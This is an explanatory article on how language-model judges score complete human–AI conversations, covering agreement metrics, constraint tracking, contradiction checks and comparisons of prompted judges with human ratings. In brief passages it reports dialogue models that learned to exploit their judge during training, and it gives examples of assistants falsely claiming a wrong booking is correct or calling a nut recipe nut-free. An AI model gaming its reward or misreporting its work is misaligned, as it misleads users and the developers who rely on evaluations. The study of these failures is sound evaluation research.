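# Judging whole conversations with language models: why prompting falls short and what fine-tuning adds

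## What does it mean for a language model to judge a conversation?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares text, most often text that another language model wrote. The text may be a single answer or a whole conversation between a person and an AI assistant. The judge receives the text and a question, such as whether the assistant was helpful or contradicted itself, and returns a rating, a class such as "satisfactory", or a choice between two candidates. Developers use the results to compare models, remove bad examples from training data and help decide whether a new version is ready for release.

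In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) had a judge read complete conversations between coding agents and a simulated user and rate how natural and coherent the agent was. By those ratings, GPT-5 mini conversed better than the larger GPT-5, although the larger model did better on the harder programming problems. A judge's verdict can also serve as the reward in training. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained dialogue models this way, and some of them learned to exploit the judge. On 50 human-annotated samples, even the strongest available judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with people at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The team then trained with a much smaller judge because Claude cost too much to call as often as training required.

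Older automatic metrics measured word overlap. BLEU and ROUGE, which came from machine translation and summarisation, count the words and phrases that a reply shares with a reference reply. This works tolerably when there are few good answers, but a conversation has many. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of someone who suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active. A model's reply accepts eagerly and mentions a new film about Turing, which is a good reply but gets a BLEU score of 0. On Twitter conversations, the best overlap metric they tried had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, and on technical support chats no overlap metric correlated significantly with them. When the human raters were split into two halves, the ratings from each half correlated at about 0.95.

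Human rating was therefore the standard, but it is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the first systematic case for using a strong model instead. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons where neither called a tie, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. *LLM-EVAL* (Lin and Chen, 2023) compared a prompted Claude model with the old metrics on six sets of chatbot replies. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.47 for Claude, 0.17 for BLEU and 0.15 for ROUGE.

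These early results are only limited evidence of how well models judge whole conversations. MT-Bench consists of 80 questions with one follow-up each. Zheng's team showed GPT-4 both full conversations in one prompt, because it lost track of earlier answers when they split the turns into separate prompts. But they told it to focus on the second question, so the well-known 85% figure is for judging replies in context.

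### Four kinds of verdict

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. A turn-level judgement is a verdict on one reply, given the conversation before it. A dialogue-level judgement is a single verdict on the whole conversation. Either can be pointwise, where the judge scores one candidate, or pairwise, where it chooses the better of two.

Suppose a user is planning a dinner and mentions, when asking for a main course, that one guest is allergic to nuts. Assistant A proposes roast chicken. The user asks for a starter and A proposes tomato soup. The user asks for a dessert and A supplies a beautifully written recipe for almond tart. Assistant B gets the same requests, proposes the same chicken and soup rather curtly, and finishes with baked pears. A sensible judge might return these verdicts:

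| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-level | A's three replies, each rated in context: 5, 5 and 1 out of 5 | After A's first two turns, pears or tart as the next reply: pears |
| Dialogue-level | A's complete conversation: 2 out of 5 | A's complete conversation or B's: B's |

A's three turn scores average 3.7, which looks respectable. The dialogue-level score is 2 because the menu could put a guest in hospital, and good food doesn't make up for that risk.

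Human evaluations can be split in the same four ways, and *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared the options on several pairs of chatbots. For pairwise turn-level evaluation, raters chatted with a bot and chose between two candidate replies at every step, answering "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" For pairwise dialogue-level evaluation, they read two finished conversations and answered "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" No method was best for every pair. Turn-level choices worked well when one bot's replies clearly fitted the context worse. Comparing whole dialogues worked best for differences that emerge only over several turns, such as a habit of writing long replies. Pointwise ratings worked well for otherwise similar bots that differed slightly in quality,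 such as two sizes of the same model.

Pairwise judging also has three practical drawbacks. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Two conversations can also be too long to judge together. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, worked with recorded talks of 25 minutes and more, and two of those exceed what many models can take in at once. Finally, pairwise judges are prone to position bias, a preference that depends on which conversation comes first. The usual precaution is to judge each pair twice with the order swapped and count a tie if the answer changes. Pointwise scoring avoids all three problems but needs a stable scale, and different judge models use the same scale differently.

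### Getting a number out of a model

The simplest way to get a score is to have the model write it. Lin and Chen used a single prompt to get several scores in a fixed format, so one call might return 3.0 for appropriateness, 2.5 for content, 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance.

The alternative uses the model's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. At the place where the rating belongs, one can look up the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" and average the ratings with those weights:

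$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot p(i)$$

Suppose the judge gives the ratings 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.02, 0.08, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The score is 0.02 + 0.16 + 1.50 + 1.20 + 0.50 = 3.38. For a second conversation, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05, and the score is 2.75. If the judge wrote down only its most likely rating, both conversations would get a 3. When some of the probability falls on tokens that are not ratings, *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues, 2024) divides each rating's probability by the total for all the ratings it uses, so that the weights add up to 1.

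Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced the weighting in *G-EVAL* for two reasons. One digit, often the 3, tends to dominate a judge's ratings, and models write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts get the same score. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the team sampled 20 answers and used the frequencies instead. On news summaries, weighting raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-3.5 but only from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-4. A broader comparison in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the weighted mean more accurate than the single most likely rating in 92 of 120 cases. The method is still used, including on finer scales. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o rates replies from 0 to 100, and if it puts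 60% probability on "30" and 40% on "40", the score is 34.

Discrimination means scoring better conversations above worse ones, and calibration means matching the human scale. Weighting mostly helps with discrimination. The decimals don't correct a judge that is too lenient by a full point.

### Prompting, examples and fine-tuning

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model given instructions. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) used a typical prompt in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*. It has the model rate fluency, coherence and common sense as 0 or 1 and overall quality from 1 to 5, defines each criterion in a sentence or two, and then supplies the full dialogue. The prompt is zero-shot because it contains no labelled dialogues. Anyone can quickly change the criteria by editing the text. The model uses its general training to fill in what the prompt leaves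 open, such as how bad a conversation must be to earn a 2.

Few-shot prompting puts a handful of labelled examples before the conversation to be judged. It doesn't change the model's weights, so every prompt has to include the examples again. This is affordable when the examples are single answers, although Zheng and colleagues found that three examples made each call four times as expensive. When each example is a long conversation, the prompt fills up quickly.

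Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, or a scoring layer on top of the model, until its outputs fit the labels on a set of conversations. The labels are the scores, classes or preferences to treat as right answers. The resulting fine-tuned judge needs no examples in its prompt. Depending on the training objective, it may write a rating, pick a class or output a number directly. Judges that output a number include reward models, which *JudgeBench* (2024) describes as scoring each response separately, so the preferred response is the one with the higher score. Labels can be coarse. For part of their evaluation, Jia and colleagues collapsed ratings from 1 to 5 into "defect" (3 or below) and "non-defect".

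### Measuring agreement with people

Whether a judge is any good depends on how far it agrees with people, and the answer can change a lot with the measure. Take five conversations that people rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a judge ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and for *n* items without ties the formula is

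$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same conversation as people do. The five conversations form ten pairs and the judge reverses two of them, so its accuracy is 80%, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. (Kendall's tau subtracts the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct pairs, which gives 0.6 here.) To apply the measure to pointwise judges, Züfle and colleagues scored each conversation separately and checked which one in each pair scored higher, so both types of judge can be compared directly. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of pairs. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two competing models widened.

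When verdicts are classes, the natural measure of agreement is the share of identical verdicts, but it overstates a judge's quality whenever one class is common. Suppose a person and a judge each call 80 of 100 dialogues good, and they give the same verdict on 80 of the 100. If they had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judge achieved, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. They agree that 70 dialogues are good and 10 are bad, so the judge missed half of the 20 dialogues the person called bad.

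A high correlation does not guarantee a high kappa. Of the 54 judges tested in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 had a correlation of 0.80 or better with human scores, but only 27 had a kappa in the range of human raters, whose kappa with each other averaged 0.80.

That last comparison relies on the human ceiling, the agreement people reach with one another. People differ about conversations, so a judge cannot be expected to match all of them. Züfle and colleagues estimated the ceiling for 200 spoken conversations about flight bookings by comparing each rater with the others. Agreement was 84.2% on which agent handled the task better and 86.7% on which sounded more human, so a judge with 80% accuracy would do nearly as well as a person there. The gap was much wider in the study by Mendonça and colleagues, where individual annotators correlated at 0.74 with the average rating of overall quality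 and GPT-4 at about 0.38. According to the paper's description, that average includes the annotator's own rating, which raises the human figure somewhat when there are only three annotators.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having better judgment. If nine people in ten prefer conversation A, two people picked at random agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person 90% of the time. This may be the only reason GPT-4's agreement with people (85%) was higher than people's agreement with each other (81%). He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, describe a related problem. Researchers often measure a judge's agreement with the median of several human ratings, then compare it with the agreement between individual humans. This favors the judge because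 the median is less noisy than a single rating. A fair comparison also scores a held-out human against the median of the rest. On ratings of code summaries, commit messages and code readability, the best judges from earlier studies all fell below that human baseline overall. These ratings are not of conversations, but the same problem applies to any noisy labels.

All of these measures can apply to single conversations or to whole systems. A team removing bad conversations from a training set needs each verdict to be right (item-level agreement). A team ranking chatbots only needs their average scores to be in the right order (system-level agreement), which is easier because averaging reduces random error. If a judge's error on a single conversation is random and typically about one point, its error on the mean of 100 conversations is about a tenth of a point. But averaging doesn't reduce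 systematic error. If the judge overrates long replies, a chatbot that writes long replies keeps its advantage no matter how many conversations are averaged.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows both effects. Five current models re-judged 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the replies of two anonymous systems. The models agreed poorly with single votes (median kappa 0.22), partly because each comparison had only one voter and individual votes are noisy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30, yet its ranking of the nine systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. GPT-6 Luna's ranking matched the human one poorly (Kendall's tau 0.17), and it favoured Anthropic's systems far more than the voters did. Before seeing the results, Han and Kim had decided that a median tau of 0.8 would show that rankings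 are reliable even when single verdicts are poor. The median was 0.67, so the common claim that errors average out failed their test.

Those were single-turn exchanges, and the only question was which reply was better. How much averaging helps also depends on the quality being judged. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), correlations between judges and human raters on 300 single samples ran from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the scores for each of the 25 models raised the correlations substantially, but the judges remained a poor substitute for human raters on deference.

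## What must a judge of a whole dialogue do that a judge of one reply need not?

Suppose the dinner-planning conversation runs to nine turns. In turn 1 the user rules out nuts because a guest is allergic, and the assistant agrees. The next seven turns deal with soup, the roast, wine, oven timings and a shopping list. In turn 9 the user asks for something sweet to serve with coffee, and the assistant gives a clear recipe for almond biscuits. If a judge sees each reply only with the message it answers, all nine deserve a 5. The conversation still fails because the recipe contains nuts, but a judge needs to see both turn 1 and turn 9 to notice.

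A turn-level judge that receives the full history can also catch the almonds, but it has only one reply to check. A dialogue-level judge has to check nine, each against the requirements that applied at the time, and then decide how much each fault matters. To do this, it must keep track of earlier commitments and a goal that may change, compare turns that are far apart, and combine its observations into one verdict.

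### Remembering what is still in force

The nut ban is a persistent constraint. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) defines this as a constraint that stays active across turns, is separate from the immediate task, and binds until the user updates or revokes it. Its test dialogues follow the constraint with plausible messages that never repeat it word for word, because a reminder would turn the test into ordinary instruction following. Reminders also make judging easier. If the user had written "still no nuts, please" in turn 9, a judge could have caught the mistake without reading any further back.

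*ComplexIF* (2026) puts the demand into a formula. Each of the *k* constraints has a check *v* that returns 1 if the final reply *r* to conversation *x* satisfies it and 0 if not, and the result is the product of the checks:

$$\text{pass}(x,r) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} v_j(x,r)$$

Suppose the user has asked for no nuts, six servings, metric units, no special equipment and less than an hour's work. The almond biscuits meet four of the five constraints, so the average is 0.8 and the product is 0. Zero is the right score if the user has an allergy, but a recipe whose only fault was measuring the flour in cups would also get 0, so a judge also has to know how serious each breach is.

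*ComplexIF* checks only the last reply. *StateWise* (2026) checks the whole conversation, which passes only if every active constraint holds at every turn.

The assistant's statements are poor evidence that it has kept to a constraint. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) labels a conversation "knows-but-violates" when the model can restate the constraints with at least 80% accuracy but has stretched or broken one. An assistant could easily write "a nut-free treat" above the almond recipe, so the judge has to check the ingredients.

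### Comparing distant turns

One way to check a reply for contradictions, described in *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020), is to pair it with each earlier utterance by the same speaker and take the highest contradiction score. The thirtieth reply needs 29 comparisons. Checking every reply in a dialogue of *n* turns needs

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, which is 10 for a 5-turn dialogue and 435 for a 30-turn one. A language model doesn't literally work through a list of pairs when it reads a transcript. The count shows how many places there are for a conflict to hide.

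Checking every pair of turns may not be enough. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) makes the usual assumption that a contradiction lies in a single pair of utterances. That works for "I'm a vegetarian" and "I had steak last night", but not for a budget. If the user has €60 to spend and the assistant proposes three courses at €25 each, any two fit the budget, but all three together cost €75. Checking every group of three turns in a 30-turn dialogue would take 4,060 comparisons.

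Almost all of these combinations are harmless, so false alarms are a serious problem. *CDConv* (2022) examined 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots, which averaged about 30 turns and roughly one contradiction each. Of those contradictions, 54% were with the dialogue history, and the rest were within one utterance or cases where the chatbot confused its role with the user's. On those figures, about one pair of turns in 800 contains a real contradiction. A judge that wrongly flagged only one sound pair in 1,000 would still raise 0.43 false alarms per conversation, nearly as many as the 0.54 real contradictions. With chatbots that contradict themselves less often, false alarms would outnumber real cases.

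A judge that checks small pieces separately still needs the whole dialogue. *VISTA* (2025) breaks replies into individual claims and verifies each one. The models doing this missed many contradictions when they could not see the full dialogue. Adding the history raised F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by 61.2 points in one comparison, mostly because the models found more of the contradictions.

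Some flaws don't exist in a single reply. A joke, for example, is repetitive only if the assistant has told it before. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) treated diversity as a quality of dialogues and not of replies. They also tested judges by shuffling the order of utterances in good dialogues, which leaves every sentence intact but ruins the conversation.

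### Following a goal that changes

Now suppose the user writes in turn 6 that the allergic guest has cancelled and nuts are fine. The almond biscuits become a good answer, but a judge that relies only on turn 1 will mark them down. *SKG-Eval* (2026) handles a similar case, in which an advertising slogan changes with the user's approval. It removes the old slogan from the statements it checks for contradictions, so the new one counts as an update.

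Other changes are less clear. Some user messages in *SEQUOR* (2026) cancel all earlier constraints at once and set a new one. If a cook who has mentioned a guest's allergy later writes "forget everything I said, let's do Italian", the allergy probably still matters. The judge must work out which constraints the user meant to cancel, which may not be clear from the wording alone.

Users often change intent from one message to the next. *Amulet* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) studied four sets of conversations with at least four user messages each. GPT-4o labeled every message with its dialogue acts, or what the message does in the conversation, such as asking a question or giving feedback. One message can perform several acts, for example by thanking the assistant and then asking about forms. The abstract reports that 60–70% of consecutive user messages have different intents, while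 the detailed analysis puts the figure at about 73%.

These figures overstate how often the goal changes. Ramnath's team checked a sample of the dialogue-act labels and judged 84% correct, so some of the changes are labelling errors. More importantly, people can do several things to reach one goal. In an example from the paper's appendix, a user asks where the control centre of Britain's National Grid is, explains that they have a delivery to make, asks for the postcode, and says they thought it began differently. The intents vary from message to message, but the user is trying to make the same delivery throughout.

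The four datasets also contain two versions of each conversation's last reply, with the preferred one labeled. GPT-4o compared the two on twelve conversational maxims. Most derive from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as they need to be. Others cover duties of an AI assistant, such as being open about its limits.

| Dataset | The two replies perform different acts | Preferred reply satisfies more maxims | Rejected reply satisfies more maxims |
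|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, test | 77% | 75% | 20% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, training | 77% | 75% | 19% |
| Nectar | 59% | 81% | 6% |
| WildFeedback | 36% | 82% | 9% |

Different acts show that two replies are doing different things, such as answering and asking a question back, but not which reply is better. The maxims usually show which is better, although in about a fifth of cases in the Anthropic data the rejected reply does better on them. The preferences concern only the last reply, so this is evidence that a good reply depends on what the user is doing at that moment, but we can infer little from it about how people judge complete conversations.

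The assistant can also drift from a goal that stays fixed. *DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) created such cases by letting an assistant follow a set procedure and then giving it a hidden instruction, for instance to skip steps. In one example the user wants to view a flat, and the assistant takes their name and announces that the viewing is booked without asking which flat. That announcement would be fine two turns later. People who did not know how the dialogues were made rated how well each followed its procedure. The average was 94 out of 100 for sound dialogues, 58 when the assistant went wrong late and 14 when it went wrong at the start. Dialogues that went wrong early also contained more bad turns (about 21, against 8 for those that went wrong latest), so the ratings don't show whether an early mistake is worse in itself.

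### Reaching one verdict

Scoring every turn of a dialogue and averaging the scores ignores their order. In one conversation about moving a train booking to Friday, the assistant misreads the date (1 out of 5), suggests a sold-out train (2), finds a suitable one (4) and books it (5). In another, it finds a suitable train (5), explains the fare (4), books the wrong day (2) and insists that the booking is correct (1). Both conversations average 3, but only the first user ends up with the right booking.

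| | Turn scores | Average | Lowest | More weight on late turns | More weight on early turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Failure | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The late weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the early weights are the same numbers reversed. Any formula that ignores order, such as the average or the lowest score, gives the two dialogues the same result.

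Using the lowest score does catch the problem in the dinner example, where a 1 for the almond biscuits and eight 5s still average 4.6. *Soda-Eval* (2024) prefers the minimum because a dialogue with a critical error can't be good. But under that rule most of the dialogues in its data got a 2, so the scores barely distinguished them.

Turn scores still carry much of the information about a dialogue's quality. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), a model trained to predict whether experts had rated a dialogue as good reached an F1 of 0.73 from combined turn-level features. Adding dialogue-level features raised this to 0.81.

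Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, found a larger gap in 40 conversations about films. Ratings of single replies explained 58% of the variation in overall impressions, while ratings of the whole dialogue, on qualities such as understanding and task completion, explained 83%. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because raters scored only three replies per conversation and the same people gave both the dialogue ratings and the overall impression. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, found a strong halo effect in ratings of dialogues from the same collection, with one general impression influencing many of the supposedly separate scores.

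A single verdict also has drawbacks. It doesn't show which reply was at fault, and *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues that it can dilute the influence of the few turns that decide whether a user is satisfied.

A judge could instead inspect every turn and fail the dialogue if it finds a serious fault. Small error rates then add up quickly. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 3% of sound turns. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one turn in a flawless 20-turn dialogue is

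$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$$

To bring this down to 5%, the judge would have to wrongly flag at most about one sound turn in 390. Requiring two flags before failing a dialogue would reduce false failures to 12%, but it would also pass the almond biscuit dialogue, which has only one bad reply.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misclassifies coconut as a nut will flag every coconut dish in a conversation, and one biased against terse replies will repeatedly flag a terse assistant. This concentrates the false flags in fewer dialogues. With a 3% false-flag rate, flawless 20-turn dialogues receive an average of 0.6 false flags each, however the errors cluster. But the share that fail because of a false flag can range from 46% if errors are independent to 3% if the judge flags every turn in some dialogues and none in the rest. The false-flag rate may also rise later in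 a conversation, when there is more history to misread.

### Whose verdict is the right one?

People don't agree on how to weigh early and late turns either. Smith and colleagues found that scores for later turns better predicted raters' final verdicts, and suggested that raters remember the latest turns best. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) also reports a larger effect for later turns. In Siro's film conversations, a successful suggestion at the end counted for more than what came before.

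In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), Chu, Ai and colleagues found the opposite. They predicted users' satisfaction with a search conversation better when they gave more weight to the early turns. Their conversations averaged about three replies, and users could leave as soon as they had an answer, so the first reply may have mattered more. Still, there is evidence for both weighted columns in the train example, and they rank the two dialogues in opposite orders.

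The user may also know things that the transcript doesn't show. Chu's team looked at 33 conversations that the user and outside raters scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Some users had marked the assistant down for slow replies, which a reader can't see. More often, users found answers too short or too long. A reader can see an answer's length, but not how much the user already knew or how patient they were.

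Missing information only partly explains why outside readers and participants rate conversations differently. In *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024), outside readers rated chatbot conversations that the participants had already scored, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.32. GPT-4's ratings of the same transcripts had a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' scores, so the text contained clues that the human readers had missed or weighed differently.

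Züfle and colleagues used both standards in one paper, with the speakers' own ratings as the reference for the recorded talks and outside raters' verdicts as the reference for the flight bookings. The choice can decide what counts as a correct judgement. A host who never notices the almonds may be delighted with the nine-turn conversation and give it a 5, while an outside reader who does notice them will give it a 1. The host's rating is correct if the label is meant to measure satisfaction, and the reader's is correct if it is meant to measure whether the assistant did its job.

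## How closely do prompted judges agree with people about whole conversations?

In September 2026, Züfle and colleagues gave the same four prompted judges two tests. The judges were open models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, so neither test shows what the strongest models can do.

### Strangers talking for half an hour

The first test used CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes. Afterwards they filled in long surveys, and their answers on topics such as enjoyment and mood were used to give 1,636 conversations a success score between 0 and 1. Three of the four judges can take both audio and transcripts as input, and the fourth takes only transcripts. Each judge rated every conversation from 0 to 10. In a separate run, each judge compared two conversations at a time and chose which was more successful.

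Züfle's team tried several prompts with each model. With some, the model gave a rating straight away, and with others it first wrote a summary or answered the survey questions. The table shows each model's results with its best prompt, which probably overstates the judges' agreement with people a little.

| Judge | Rank correlation | General pairs, scored separately | General pairs, shown together | Clear pairs, scored separately | Clear pairs, shown together |
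|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: the longer transcript wins | – | 61.3% | 61.3% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, text | 0.24 | 66.4% | 52.2% | 94.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, audio | 0.09 | 52.1% | 52.5% | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal, text | 0.21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal, audio | 0.32 | 66.3% | 50.0% | 93.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B, text | 0.24 | 59.8% | 61.3% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
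| Qwen3-Omni 30B, audio | 0.20 | 62.1% | 59.3% | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, text | 0.28 | 62.8% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 91.0% |

The best correlation was 0.32. For roughly bell-shaped scores, a correlation *r* translates into the share of random pairs that a judge puts in the right order:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

At 0.32, that is about 60%. The general pairs in the table are somewhat easier than random ones, because the team only paired conversations whose success scores differed by more than 0.1. That is more than the standard deviation of the scores, which was 0.094 in a representative set of 32 conversations. Even so, no judge reached 70%, and always picking the longer transcript would get 61.3%.

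The clear pairs match each of the 91 most successful conversations with each of the 35 least successful. Three set-ups got more than 90% of these pairs right by scoring each conversation separately. The length rule also did well on them, presumably because people who are enjoying themselves keep talking.

When shown two conversations together, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 picked whichever came first about 90% of the time. Each clear pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first is right exactly half the time. Qwen2.5 ordered 94.3% of the clear pairs correctly when it scored transcripts one at a time, but only 55.0% when it saw them side by side. The two larger models did better with side-by-side conversations, but Qwen3.5 gained almost nothing from the direct comparison.

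Weak judging may not be the only reason for the low correlations. Of the 1,636 conversations, 1,510 fall into a broad middle band of success, where large differences are rare. The labels also record how two people felt, and nobody measured how well a human reader could guess that from the transcript. The outside readers in Svikhnushina and Pu's study also had a low correlation, at 0.32.

### Booking a flight

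The second test rules out that explanation. In each of its 200 voice calls, a person speaks to a human agent or one of four commercial AI systems to book a flight for two or reschedule one passenger. All five agents handled each of the 40 tasks, so raters could compare five attempts at the same task. They agreed with each other 84–87% of the time on which agent handled the task better and which sounded more human.

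Prompted judges mostly did not agree closely with people. Always choosing the shorter call matches people's judgment 65.0% of the time on the task and 60.4% on sounding human. Only Phi-4, listening to the audio, beat that rule, with 67.2% on sounding human. Two other results were significantly better than chance. Qwen2.5 got 64.7% on the task from transcripts, and a relay in which Phi-4 described the audio and Qwen3.5 judged the description got 59.3% on sounding human. Qwen2.5's figure is an average over two speech recognition systems, and its accuracy differed by about 17 points between them, so the accuracy of a judge that reads transcripts depends heavily on how they were produced.

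Qwen3-Omni scored below chance when given audio of the calls, with 38.4% on the task and 37.9% on sounding human. Always choosing the longer call would score 35.0% and 39.6%. Züfle's team did not test whether the model favored longer conversations, but the figures are consistent with that. Such a preference would help on CANDOR, where longer conversations tend to be better, and hurt here, where a long call often means that something went wrong. The paper's method for putting different judges on one scale can't correct this because it doesn't change any judge's ranking.

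### Ten qualities at once

*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to score whole dialogues on ten qualities, held as part of DSTC12, the twelfth round of a series of challenges for dialogue researchers. Students chatted with six chatbots for roughly 15 turns each, on topics ranging from finding a flat to something silly, and then filled in a survey. The test set had 120 of these conversations. Entrants could only use open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

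The organisers' baseline, a single prompt for Llama 3 8B, came first with an average correlation of 0.1681. Team 1 combined prompted models with small trained ones, and Team 2 used a more detailed prompt for Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are negative where the judge apparently ranked conversations in the opposite order to the students.

| Quality | Llama 3 8B baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
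|---|---|---|---|
| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The official average ignores the signs, because entrants might have scored some qualities upside down. With the signs kept, the baseline's average drops to about 0.12. With 120 conversations, a correlation below about 0.18 is also hard to tell from zero, and 20 of the 30 in the table are smaller than that. (The organisers call most of the correlations significant, which is difficult to square with the size of the test set.)

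The judges probably disagreed with the students partly because they were answering different questions. The students judged proactivity by whether replies moved the conversation "along different topics", while the baseline was asked whether the chatbot anticipated user needs. Its prompt defined both skill and talent as knowledge of the subject, in nearly the same words, whereas the students just said whether their partner seemed skilled or talented. The judges did best on repetition and overall quality, where they and the students had answered much the same question. All the ratings also came from only six participants, so some of the variation may come from how generous each of them was, which a judge can't tell from a transcript.

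None of this explains why all the automatic judges favoured Mistral's model relative to the other chatbots, while the students ranked it significantly lower. The organisers found no explanation, though they suspect this disagreement caused much of the drop in correlation from the development data to the test set. Averaging can't remove an error like this, so these judges would have misled a developer choosing among the six chatbots.

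### Some qualities are easier than others

Three papers from 2026 compared newer judges with people on one quality at a time. In King and Flanigan's study of coding dialogues, people rated 360 complete conversations from 1 to 3 for naturalness and coherence. The judge's agreement with them, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. The judge was Gemma 4 31B, and the weighting counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

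The naturalness figure was higher partly because some failures were obvious. In 23–34% of the dialogues with Devstral, a coding model, the agent never replied to the user, and GPT-5 sometimes repeated parts of its instructions. To assess coherence, the judge had to check that each message followed from the last and that the whole conversation was heading towards a solution.

The judge was better at ranking systems than at rating individual conversations. Among the 12 combinations of model and agent design, 42 pairs differed significantly in human ratings of naturalness, and the judge ordered all of them correctly. For coherence, it ordered 43 of 51 such pairs correctly. These results are compatible with the modest kappas because each combination's score averages 30 conversations, and pairs that people rated about equally are excluded.

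In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) used GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, to judge assistants that look things up for a user. Each conversation contains a first request and two follow-ups. The judge's kappa with people was 0.68 on whether the assistant had fully resolved a request, and 0.53 on five aspects of the whole dialogue's quality (consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability).

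The judge's quality scores and its verdicts on whether requests were resolved ranked the nine models very differently, with a correlation of only 0.23 between the two rankings. GPT-5.4 mini had the best quality score but resolved only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest share. One of its dialogues scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality even though the same judge marked all three requests as failed. The assistant made few tool calls and wrote fluent answers, and the quality rubric rewards both. A developer who wants to know whether users' requests were resolved should have the judge assess that directly.

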